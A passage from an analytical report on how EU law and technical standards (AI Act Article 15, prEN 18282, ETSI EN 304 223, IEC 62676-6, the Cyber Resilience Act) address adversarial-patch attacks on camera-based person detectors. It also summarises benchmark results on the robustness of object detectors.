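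The power station is the hardest case. The Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. An intrusion alarm at a substation arguably fits. But the preamble's examples, water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls, deal with accidents, so a provider could argue that an intrusion alarm is different. Traffic cameras are easier to classify. A camera that counts cars for a planning department is not a safety component, but one that stops traffic when it detects a pedestrian in a tunnel probably is. Its failure could endanger life, which is the concern about infrastructure described in *AI Act*, the European Commission's official summary.

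The border entry is unusual in covering systems that detect people without identifying them. The same object detector could be high-risk on a border tower and outside Article 15 on a warehouse roof, although the same patch would defeat it in both places. The difference follows from the Act's purpose, which is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A warehouse owner whose stock is stolen has a contract and an insurer to rely on. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are outside the Act entirely.

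Under the draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider defines. A company that sells a detector for shops does not have to meet the high-risk duties just because a border agency might buy it. Anyone who changes its purpose to a high-risk one may take on those duties instead. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a company can also become the provider by putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system or by substantially modifying one. An installer that rebrands cameras could therefore become responsible for the robustness of a detector it did not build and cannot inspect.

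A provider also cannot avoid the duties by adding a guard who confirms each alarm. The European Commission states in the draft that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if they profile people. The exemption is for functions that do not materially influence the outcome. A border detector influences the outcome even if an officer reviews its alarms, though its task may look preparatory, because it determines which scenes the officer looks at and the officer cannot correct a missed detection.

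The draft also classifies several AI components as one system if their joint output influences a decision. A supplier could not split a border system into a detector, a tracker and an alarm rule and claim that each part is harmless. This is consistent with a duty on the whole system, since a tracker can filter out some of the detector's mistakes and pass on others.

None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research cites the missing standards as one reason. Systems already on the market before the rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and cameras often stay installed for many years.

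### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

The details of the duty to manage attacks will come mainly from prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The draft supports Article 15(5) and is meant to become a harmonised standard.

Its structure is closer to an attack test than the wording of Article 15 suggests. Clause 10.3, on adversarial attacks and model evasion, has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Clause 11 covers verification and testing. Within it, clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing: how to identify relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Clause 11.2 covers the events in a system's life that trigger testing, and clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria.

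CEN and CENELEC sell the full draft, but the free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. The sample shows that the draft addresses attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria, but not what it requires on either. Clause 11.9 shares one page with four other headings and covers every kind of AI system, from software that sorts job applications to cameras, so a list of limits for each attack on each type of system would not fit there. It is still unclear whether the provider must set a limit before testing or meet some general criterion.

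The scope refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but other parts of the introduction leave more to the provider. Under Principle 3, a provider may replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative measure if it can justify this in the technical documentation. This is sensible for an installer that cannot run a white-box attack because it has no access to a detector's internal parameters. It could instead send the detector many images and work from the outputs. But the installer would then use the weaker test on the products it knows least about, and a supplier could make the white-box attack unattainable by refusing to share its model.

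Principle 4 rules out any guarantee against all attacks and ties protection to the state of the art. This gives the general duty an advantage, because the level of protection considered adequate can rise as researchers publish stronger patches, without a new edition of the standard. A provider that still tests with patterns from 2019 would struggle to call its testing state of the art.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example may not cover the printed patches used against cameras. It requires a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input, and gives artificial noise patterns as its example. A patch 40 cm square on someone's chest is not small in any ordinary sense. The patch would still come under clause 10.3, because the draft's definition of model evasion has no such limit and covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. But the headings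 of clause 11.5 use the term "adversarial attacks", which a note in the definitions ties to adversarial examples. Unless clause 11.5 itself prevents it, a provider could test with faint digital noise, leave out printed patches and argue that it had followed the definition. Adding one sentence to the definition would remove the doubt.

There may not be time to add it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's notice of the draft, gave 15 July 2026 as the end of the public comment period in Germany. Under an exceptional procedure for AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allow publication without a final vote if the first consultation has a positive outcome. Comments are then held for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, even a flaw that every commenter noticed could remain in the first edition.

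CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the outcome. A standards catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, and in October European Parliament Research listed every requested standard as unfinished except the one on quality management. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission in November to make the development of these standards more transparent.

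### The separate robustness standard

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 needs its own standard, and work on that one is much further behind. The original plan, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, was a joint document on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, begun in May 2025. CEN and CENELEC have since split it into two projects, which DIN lists as Part 4 (accuracy) and Part 5 (robustness), both begun on 4 August 2026. That leaves about 16 months to finish the robustness standard before the rules for Annex III apply, and the earlier standards took longer.

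Official guidance can be out of date even on the numbering of draft standards. A non-binding guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, cites prEN 18229-2 as a key reference. In the list kept by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards, that number now belongs to a document on transparency. The only listed draft whose title mentions computer vision is prEN 18281, on evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems, and its title does not mention attacks.

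These delays weaken the claim that a general duty avoids the slowness of standards. The law can name evasion in one line, but providers still want to know what will satisfy an inspector, and the EU postponed the duty partly because nobody had written that down. *Lost in Vagueness* similarly criticises the planned standards, which aim to cover all uses, for lacking detail. The Commission had recognised in its request that providers need a range of technical options suited to each system's purpose.

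### ETSI's baseline

ETSI has already finished a shorter document, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It grew out of a British government code of practice and applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", along with unexpected inputs and system failure. ETSI defines an adversarial attack by its specially crafted input and its purpose, with no limit on size, so a printed patch clearly qualifies.

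The provision is stricter than Article 15 in one respect, because it omits the qualifier "where appropriate". But it is voluntary and contains no measure of success. No detector withstands every attack, so no product would meet the provision if it were read literally, while a generous assessor could accept any product whose developer had thought about the problem.

Principle 9, on testing, has to do the practical work. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference between them decides what a buyer can insist on:

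| Subject | Provision | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Developers test everything they release as part of a security assessment | 5.2.5-1 | Shall |
| System operators test before deployment, with the developer's support | 5.2.5-2 | Shall |
| Both use independent security testers with relevant skills | 5.2.5-2.1 | Should |
| Developers share their findings with operators | 5.2.5-3 | Should |
| Developers check whether outputs reveal non-public details of the model or its training data | 5.2.5-4 | Should |
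| Developers check whether outputs give users unintended influence over the system | 5.2.5-4.1 | Should |

The operator of a camera system may be the installer or the site's owner. The operator must test the system before deployment, but Principle 9 gives it no right to see what the developer found. Neither the operator nor the developer has to use an outside tester, and the principle does not specify evasion attacks. The recommended list of threats to model under Principle 3 also omits evasion, giving data poisoning and two attacks on private data as its examples. A developer could satisfy the testing provision with an ordinary security assessment that looked for weak passwords and exposed interfaces, without ever putting an adversarial patch in front of the camera. The developer would then have little evidence for the claim that the system withstands attacks.

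Two provisions elsewhere in the standard may be worth more to a buyer. If developers identify a security threat that they cannot resolve, they must tell the system operator, who must tell the users. A developer that knows a patch will hide people from its detector would therefore have to disclose it. Unfortunately, this gives developers a reason not to look for threats, since they only have to disclose the ones they identify. ETSI also recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and testing it again, which ought to be a requirement for cameras.

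In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post for the British government department behind the original code, Hall calls the requirements clear and testable and recommends the standard as a reference for procurement. An auditor can check whether somebody carried out a security assessment, but can't check whether a camera withstands attacks until somebody chooses the attack and the permitted failure rate. ETSI has left the evaluation method to a companion document on conformance assessment, TS 104 216. In January 2026, a notice on Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, described that document as still in development. Until the method is available, a tender that cites EN 304 223 should add its own attack test, or the bidders will each supply a different one. Meeting the standard also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission asked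 CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the standards on high-risk systems.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers have had a duty of this kind for longer. The AI Act leaves the technical rules for cars mostly to vehicle law, where UN Regulation 155 governs cybersecurity. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to run a management system for cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take proportionate measures and test whether those measures work, but it leaves the choice of tests largely to them.

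Its Annex 5 lists threats the manufacturer must consider, but adversarial images are not among them. Most entries concern servers, communications, software updates and physical access. The closest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet placed near a gearbox sensor. Putting stickers on a road sign also manipulates what a sensor collects, so a careful manufacturer would include it, but a less careful one could read the entry as covering only hardware tampering.

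Safety standards do not close this gap. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera misreads a dirty stop sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so if someone causes the same misreading with a sticker, the case falls to the cybersecurity team. The same remedy might work in both cases, such as a map that records where stop signs are, but the safety and cybersecurity teams could each assume that the other had tested for the problem.

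ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the industry's specification on safety and AI. It covers the risks from an AI component's inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and manufacturers are expected to support their safety claims with evidence. The published scope does not mention adversarial images. A detector that fails because of an adversarial patch has produced an inadequate output, so the specification's methods could apply. However, a manufacturer would still have to decide to include attackers in its analysis, and the scope sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed.

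The vehicle rules thus share the AI Act's flexibility but do not explicitly mention adversarial examples. Unlike Article 15, Regulation 155 requires an approval authority or its technical service to test a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has carried out the measures it documented. The authority or service tests a sample, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated as high. The certificate for the management system also expires after three years. A manufacturer that rated adversarial images as a low risk might avoid a test of them, but it could not rely on its own documents alone.

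### Compliance on paper

Critics of general duties object that a provider can satisfy them with a well-written file. Published results show how easily this could happen. A provider whose product uses YOLO11s could identify evasion as a threat but assume that attackers know nothing about the model. It could test with the older clothing patterns from Liang and colleagues' comparison, find that they have no effect, and record a pass whatever limit it had set. Every statement in the file would be true, even though a patch made for YOLO11s can hide most people from the model.

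Under the AI Act, most camera systems listed in Annex III can go on sale without anyone outside the company reviewing their documentation. The provider either assesses its own system or uses a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the task. Only the biometric systems in Annex III can require a notified body, and even their providers can generally choose self-assessment if they follow harmonised standards in full. Providers assess the other listed systems themselves, including border detectors that do not identify people and safety components of critical infrastructure. High-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate follows the procedures of those laws, which generally involve an outside body. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues question whether several of the Act's procedures suit AI systems,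 and argue that its reliance on older product laws leads it to classify risk in a way that neglects dangers specific to AI.

Defenders can answer that the technical documentation has legal consequences. It must contain signed and dated test reports, and the authorities can demand it. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A buyer who reads "tested against printed patterns from 2019" can ask for a better test. Providers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A manager who has to sign a test report may well order a more serious test than one who only has to complete a checklist.

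Such penalties deter best when failures are discovered, and evasion attacks are hard to notice. If a detector misses an intruder, the log records no alarm. Even if the theft is discovered, the footage may show only a person in a patterned jacket, and the provider can plausibly blame poor lighting for the miss. To prove otherwise, the authority would have to obtain the model and reproduce the attack, which takes skills that few inspectors have.

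The objection is therefore serious for Article 15 as it stands, but it does not defeat general duties. Regulation 155 shows that an authority can leave the choice of measures to the manufacturer and still test a sample itself. Authorities that enforce the AI Act can also obtain products and test them. If they attacked a few border and traffic systems each year with new adversarial patches made for each model, a provider could no longer rely on passing only the tests it chose. The authority would not need a universal pass mark, because it could compare its result with the level stated in the instructions and ask the provider to explain the difference.

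## The case for testing ordinary performance and device security first

If an authority can afford test attacks on a few border systems each year, some specialists would first spend that money on measuring how well the systems detect people in the rain. They argue that most failures come from darkness, bad weather, poorly placed cameras and insecure devices, and that an intruder has cheaper ways to beat a camera than an optimised pattern.

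The argument rests mainly on how often each problem occurs. Suppose 1,000 intruders enter a yard over several years, half of them at night, and the detector finds 92% of them by day and 70% at night. It misses 40 people by day and 150 at night. Better lighting that raised the night figure to 85% would prevent 75 of those misses. If ten of the 1,000 wore an adversarial patch that hid 40% of the wearers the detector would otherwise find, the patches would add about three misses. Nearly a quarter of all intruders would have to wear one before the patches caused as many misses as the poor lighting. These figures are invented, and few site owners could supply real ones. But every site has to detect intruders at night, and a buyer would need some reason to think that patches are common before testing for them first.

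### Cheaper ways past a camera

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines whether a motivated attacker would choose the attacks that researchers most often cited. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A driver who wants to avoid a traffic fine can obscure the number plate, which also defeats a person who reviews the photograph. At a guarded door, a good disguise is better than patterned spectacles because it deceives the guard as well as the software.

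An intruder facing a yard camera has similarly simple options, such as approaching from outside its view or covering the lens. But covering or disabling the camera can trigger a fault alarm, while an adversarial patch leaves a live, normal-looking picture on the screen.

The easiest attack is to change nothing and hope that the model makes one of its ordinary mistakes, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". A defence that makes a model less accurate on ordinary images therefore helps this attacker. In one comparison of image classifiers that they reproduce, a hardened model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

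A buyer can do the same sum for a detector. Take one that finds 920 of 1,000 people in clean images and 552 under attack, and a hardened version that finds 880 and 750. The hardened version loses 40 detections per 1,000 ordinary intruders and gains 198 per 1,000 who wear a patch. If p is the share of intruders who wear one, the two versions miss equally many people when

40 × (1 − p) = 198 × p

which gives p = 40/238, or about 17%. If fewer than one intruder in six wears a patch, the hardened version misses more people overall. The sum changes if resistance costs nothing in ordinary accuracy, for example because a buyer can choose between two existing detectors that do equally well on clean images. In that case even a rare attack justifies choosing the more resistant one.

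Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his colleagues, and the paper includes his dissent. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. A burglar cannot plan around an ordinary miss, but a patch that has worked once will probably work again. The share of intruders who wear patches could also rise, since thieves would have a reason to adopt them once word spread that they worked. Goodfellow thought it unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is never present or that one always is.

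The paper's argument is a strong objection to tests that use faint digital noise, but a much weaker one to tests that use a printed pattern. Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticise research on defences against changes too small for a person to notice. They could find no convincing real use for these defences, and wanted tests with more realistic attackers. In their own experiment, they altered only the background of pictures of handwritten digits, and a leading defence failed every time. They describe the adversarial patch as similar in spirit to this attack.

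### Attackers who do not compute gradients

Researchers usually make a patch by computing gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

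Their best evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals build fake websites to steal passwords. In a 2023 presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues describe data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of the field.

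Academic papers on adversarial machine learning seldom consider the money or effort involved. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 such papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect but accept attacks with little detail on how they would work against a real system. A buyer who reads only the attack literature may therefore overestimate the threat.

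*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to software that detects intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients or send it queries, so the paper argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks bring too little benefit to justify the resources they use. Cameras are easier to study, because an attacker can buy the same camera and test it at home as often as they like.

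The phishing evidence is also incomplete because the researchers examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they would have missed any page that fooled it completely. When they addressed whether real attackers compute gradients, they wrote in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Phishers can also put up thousands of crude pages and profit from the few that get through, while someone who breaks into a guarded warehouse may have only one attempt and more reason to prepare.

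An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an adversary who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This takes more trials but doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Attacks are also starting to require less expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences against adversarial images unaided. The best agent broke 21% of the defences in their original research code, and another agent broke 75% of simplified versions written as exercises. Those results date from March 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since. The benchmark covers only digital attacks on classifiers whose code is available, so it doesn't show that an agent could design a working adversarial jacket, but it does weaken any argument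 that depends on the attack needing a specialist.

This evidence supports spending on lighting before patch tests at most ordinary sites. The case is weaker for sites that attract well-prepared intruders, who are most likely to look for a quiet method.

### What IEC 62676-6 tests

Until February 2026, buyers who wanted to put ordinary performance first had no international standard to cite. That month, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published Part 6 of *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications*, the result of a project on testing video analytics that it had accepted in 2017. When the work began, Security World Market, a trade publication, reported that end users had no way of assessing the products on offer and were often disappointed.

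The standard covers both live analysis and the later examination of recordings. It divides the functions of video analytics into two groups, which a tester can combine with different conditions:

| Element | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core capability | Recognising an object or a simple activity | Classifying an object; noticing that it stops, starts or changes direction |
| Complex capability | Recognising a scenario made up of several activities | Loitering, perimeter intrusion, tailgating, an abandoned bag, a person who has fallen |
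| Degree of difficulty | The conditions in which the system has to work | Indoor, outdoor, night, cloud, shake, obscuration |

"Cloud" includes poor light and strong shadows, and "shake" includes wind and vibration. A buyer could use these terms to ask for intrusion detection that works outdoors, at night, on a pole that sways in the wind. That requirement would be far more useful than a brochure's claim of 95% accuracy in unstated conditions. The core capabilities matter for security because the more complex capabilities depend on them.

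In the main form of the test, the tester plays recorded footage into the system, which sends out its alarms as structured data. Each recording comes with a list of which events occur and when, called the ground truth. Software compares the alarms with this list and counts the correct alarms, false alarms and missed events, and a spreadsheet converts the counts into a grade.

Suppose the footage contains 200 intrusions, and the system raises 180 correct alarms and 45 false ones. Its recall, the share of real events it caught, is 180/200 = 90%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, is 180/225 = 80%. A common way to combine the two is the F1 score:

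F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here the score is about 0.85. A system that raised an alarm every minute would have high recall but poor precision, which would lower its score. The grade depends on where the limits are set, and the standard's contents list includes "Evaluation score threshold examples", which suggests that certifiers or buyers may have to set their own. IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies.

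Recorded footage cannot go directly into a camera that does its analysis on board. For such cameras, IEC includes annexes on showing the test scene on an LED screen for the camera to film.

The contents list and scope of IEC 62676-6 do not include an adversarial test. This is based on IEC's free preview, and the full text could mention attacks under a general heading such as "Real-time video analysis based on newer learning technology". But an attack test with its own procedure and grade would probably have its own heading, as the night and shake tests do.

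### The national schemes behind the standard

Much of IEC 62676-6 comes from older national schemes. The British one, i-LIDS (Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems), is a government collection of annotated footage for testing and certifying video analytics. The standard reproduces several of its scenarios, including parked vehicles, tracking across several cameras and the "sterile zone", an area where nobody should be, such as the strip beside a fence.

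In IPVM's *Standardized Testing For Video Analytics Accuracy?*, an undated forum discussion among security professionals, one participant praises i-LIDS for including rain, fog, snow, sudden changes of light, moving foliage, foxes and rabbits. This participant argued that detecting people was easy and that the hard part was ignoring everything else. Others considered the scenarios unrealistic for many sites, saw little use of the scheme outside Britain and the Commonwealth, and preferred a trial at the customer's own site. One warned that manufacturers often choose easy scenarios and then deceive themselves about how well a product works. These are a few people's opinions, but they explain the appeal of an independent test and its main limitation, which is that no library of footage can cover the conditions at every site.

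The Korean framework covers loitering, intrusion and abandoned objects. IEC's bibliography attributes it to KISA, Korea's internet security agency, and dates it to 2016. One device plays the video, the system under test analyses it, and another device compares the alarms with the ground truth. Korea contributed a clause on evaluation and a list of footage for certification to the IEC standard.

China's framework is GB 30147, which the IEC bibliography dates to 2015. About a fifth of the IEC document is an annex on the Chinese repository, which lists test sequences for ten functions, including intrusion, line crossing and crowd density. The IEC headings for all three countries' material cover ordinary events and difficult conditions but do not mention people who try to deceive the detector.

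### Adding attack footage

A tester could add attack footage to the IEC set-up with few changes. They would film the same person on the same route three times: in ordinary clothes, with a plain panel on the chest, and with an adversarial patch of the same size. Each time, the system should report an intrusion at a known moment. The plain panel, like Liang and colleagues' grey patch, would let the tester distinguish the effect of the patch's pattern from that of simply covering the chest. The tester could treat the patch as another level of difficulty and combine it with night or camera shake.

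This would improve on most published experiments by grading alarms rather than bounding boxes in single frames, so the result would cover the tracker and the alarm rule. The same equipment could play footage with altered pixels to test what happens when someone tampers with the video on the network.

The attack clips would need their own score. If a system raises an alarm for 180 of 200 ordinary intruders but for none of 20 wearing a patch, its combined recall is still 82%, which might earn a good grade.

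A fixed library would miss patches made for a particular detector. To include them, the laboratory would have to film new footage for each product or paste new patches into old footage, which would be less realistic.

Replayed footage also leaves out the tested camera's own processing. It contains instead the exposure, noise reduction and compression of the camera that recorded it. This matters most for faint changes to an image, since a large printed pattern probably survives processing better. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) points out that JPEG compression can erase subtle adversarial perturbations, so a recording might contain an attack that the tested camera would have removed, or lack one that it would have preserved.

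If testers play attack footage on an LED screen, the tested camera processes the scene itself, but it films glowing pixels instead of cloth. A screen cannot reproduce body heat for a thermal camera or the way a jacket reflects an infrared lamp at night. Attack footage would therefore work best as a cheap first check. A bad result would be a good reason to investigate, but a good result would be little evidence that the product could resist an attacker who had studied it.

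### What device security rules cover

A security camera is also a computer on a network, and attackers have exploited this. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over large numbers of cameras and other devices by trying a short list of factory passwords. In March 2021 hackers obtained administrator credentials and watched live video from about 150,000 cameras supplied by Verkada, a US company. Someone with that kind of access may be able to switch off the alarm rule, and would then not need an adversarial patch to avoid triggering an alarm.

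The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Several of them also make attacks on the detector harder:

| Requirement | Likely effect for a camera |
|---|---|
| Secure default settings and control of access | Strangers cannot easily change the alarm rules |
| Protection of data and programs against manipulation | Altering footage on the network, or replacing the model, becomes harder |
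| Confidentiality of stored and transmitted data | Copying the model to prepare a white-box attack becomes harder |
| Security updates, normally for at least five years | The manufacturer can send out a retrained detector |
| Records of relevant internal activity | Investigators can trace tampering with the device, but a patch leaves no unusual login |

The Act also requires the manufacturer to test the product's security regularly, but it does not prescribe a test. It lists home security cameras as "important" products, which face stricter assessment. That entry covers smart home products, so a professional camera at a warehouse would not normally fall under it.

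Some camera makers use IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Its requirements include user authentication, software integrity, secure development and network separation. Its four security levels range from protection against casual misuse to protection against well-funded specialists. The series also requires components to validate their inputs, but this requirement is aimed at malformed or out-of-range data. An image of a person in a patterned jacket is well formed, so a camera could meet a high security level and still fail to detect that person.

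It is less clear whether the Cyber Resilience Act itself covers printed patches. The Act requires products to have no known "exploitable vulnerability", defined as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". A detector's weakness to a patch that reliably hides people seems to fit that definition. Read literally, however, the rule would exclude almost every detector, as would ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks. A less strict reading is possible because the Act ties its detailed requirements to the manufacturer's risk assessment.

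A manufacturer could also argue that a patch does not create a cybersecurity risk. The Act defines such a risk by the loss that an "incident" could cause, and takes its definition of an incident from the EU's directive on network security. That directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The picture of the jacket is authentic and unaltered, but the intrusion alarm is a service, and it has stopped working for that intruder. For an ordinary warehouse camera, either reading is defensible until an authority or court decides.

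### High-risk cameras under both acts

The legal position is clearer for cameras that count as high-risk under the AI Act, such as those that detect people at a border. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, their manufacturers can satisfy the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15. The product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

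Without the last condition, good passwords and regular updates might have been enough to satisfy a duty that expressly covers adversarial examples. Article 12 also does not change the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness, so the manufacturer must separately show that the camera works in conditions such as fog.

The required risk assessment should therefore cover adversarial inputs. Recital 77 of the AI Act states that the assessment for a high-risk system "should consider" attempts to alter its behaviour, including through adversarial attacks, and the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act contains the same idea. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, and the Cyber Resilience Act's binding article on risk assessment does not mention adversarial attacks. However, a manufacturer that left them out would struggle to demonstrate the protection that Article 15 of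 the AI Act requires.

Most cameras also do not need an outside assessor under the combined rules. The AI Act's procedure normally applies, and for a border camera that does not identify people, that procedure is self-assessment. The main exception is for products that the Cyber Resilience Act lists as important or critical, which must follow that Act's own procedure for the cybersecurity requirements. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman, nine days after the AI Act's duties begin for border cameras and other Annex III uses.

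Buyers can act before either date. The Cyber Resilience Act allows any organisation, public or private, to set stricter requirements for the products it buys, but a member state's requirements must be necessary and proportionate to their purpose. A warehouse owner could ask for a night-time IEC 62676-6 grade, proof of secure updates and an adversarial-patch test in the same tender, even if the law required none of them for that camera.

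## Whether a robustness result for one detector holds for another

An adversarial-patch test in a warehouse owner's tender would cover one version of one detector. The supplier may sell several versions and will probably replace them all before the cameras are replaced. A result is more useful if it also applies to the supplier's other current and future versions, and a pass mark makes sense only if different suppliers' results are comparable. Published comparisons give little reason to expect either, though some of the variation in results comes from the tests rather than the detectors.

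Most object detectors belong to one of three families. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and labels in a single pass over the image. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, pick out regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. Transformer detectors, such as DETR, use attention to relate different parts of the image to each other before they predict boxes. Nearly all detectors start with a backbone, a general-purpose network that turns pixels into features for the rest of the detector, and detectors from different families can use the same backbone.

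### Seven detectors under the same attacks

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on seven detectors in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. All seven were trained on COCO and tested on VOC2007, both public image datasets. The attacks make faint pixel changes across the whole image. The researchers left out patches because the usual measures of faint change do not suit them, so the benchmark is better evidence about how detectors compare than about printed patches.

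The table gives mAP in percent on clean images and under two of the attacks. OSFD is designed to cause any wrong output, and in this test the researchers generated it using YOLOv3. EBAD is designed to make the detector mislabel objects, and they generated it using YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The scores under attack are calculated from the percentage losses that the benchmark reports.

| Detector | Family | Backbone | Clean | OSFD | EBAD |
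|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | One-stage | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 6.6 | 19.3 |
| FCOS | One-stage | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 5.8 | 48.1 |
| YOLOX | One-stage | CSPNet | 87.5 | 13.7 | 76.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 7.4 | 21.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Two-stage | Swin-T | 86.9 | 12.6 | 72.0 |
| DETR | Transformer | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 8.4 | 37.0 |
| DINO | Transformer | Swin-L | 89.6 | 65.1 | 85.6 |

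A buyer who required an mAP of at least 50 under attack would accept only DINO if the laboratory tested with OSFD. YOLOX and Mask R-CNN would also pass if the laboratory used EBAD. The ranking changes too, with FCOS last under OSFD but fourth under EBAD.

### What accounts for the differences

Detector family accounts for little of the difference in robustness. FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DETR come from three different families but share the ResNet-50 backbone, and the OSFD attack reduced their clean scores by 92.6%, 90.7% and 89.5%. DINO, a transformer detector like DETR, lost only 27.3%. It also has a newer design and a much larger backbone, and the benchmark cannot separate the effects of the two.

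DINO had another advantage because nobody in this benchmark used DINO itself to make an attack. When Winter and colleagues made OSFD on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller relative of DINO's, DINO's loss rose to 40.2%. DINO therefore seemed robust partly because it was unlike the models the researchers had used to make the attacks.

In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested DINO, the most resistant detector in the benchmark, with a white-box attack, which requires access to the model's files and the ability to alter its input. The attack, again a faint change to the whole image, reduced the mAP of a DINO with the same type of backbone from 56.8 to 1.4. In the older results they list for comparison, attacks made on other models had left it with an mAP between 42.3 and 50.7.

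Larger versions of the same detector were only slightly more robust overall. Jayasundara and colleagues attacked several versions of DINO with one fixed method. The smallest, with 48 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), lost 92% of its clean score. A version with 219 million lost 93%, and one with more than a billion lost 81%, which left it with an mAP of 11.6. Nguyen and colleagues found a slight benefit from size in RTMDet, a one-stage detector, when they tested it against attacks made on other models. The smallest version lost 12.3% and the largest 9.8%.

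Training data can affect a detector's robustness without changing its clean score. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on ordinary images from the same collection as the test images. Its clean mAP stayed at 75.8, but its score under a weak version of the EBAD attack rose from 22.0 to 48.7. Under the OSFD attack, it rose only from 6.6 to 8.3.

The choice of attack made the largest difference. In Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation, DETR looked like the most robust of seven detectors because a white-box version of EBAD lowered its mAP by only 8%. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack lowered it by 98%, with a slightly tighter limit on the change to each pixel. The two studies score mAP differently, but that doesn't explain such a large gap, so DETR's apparent robustness in the first evaluation was mostly due to the attack used. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*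 (2024) likewise concludes that DETR's attention mechanism does not protect it sufficiently.

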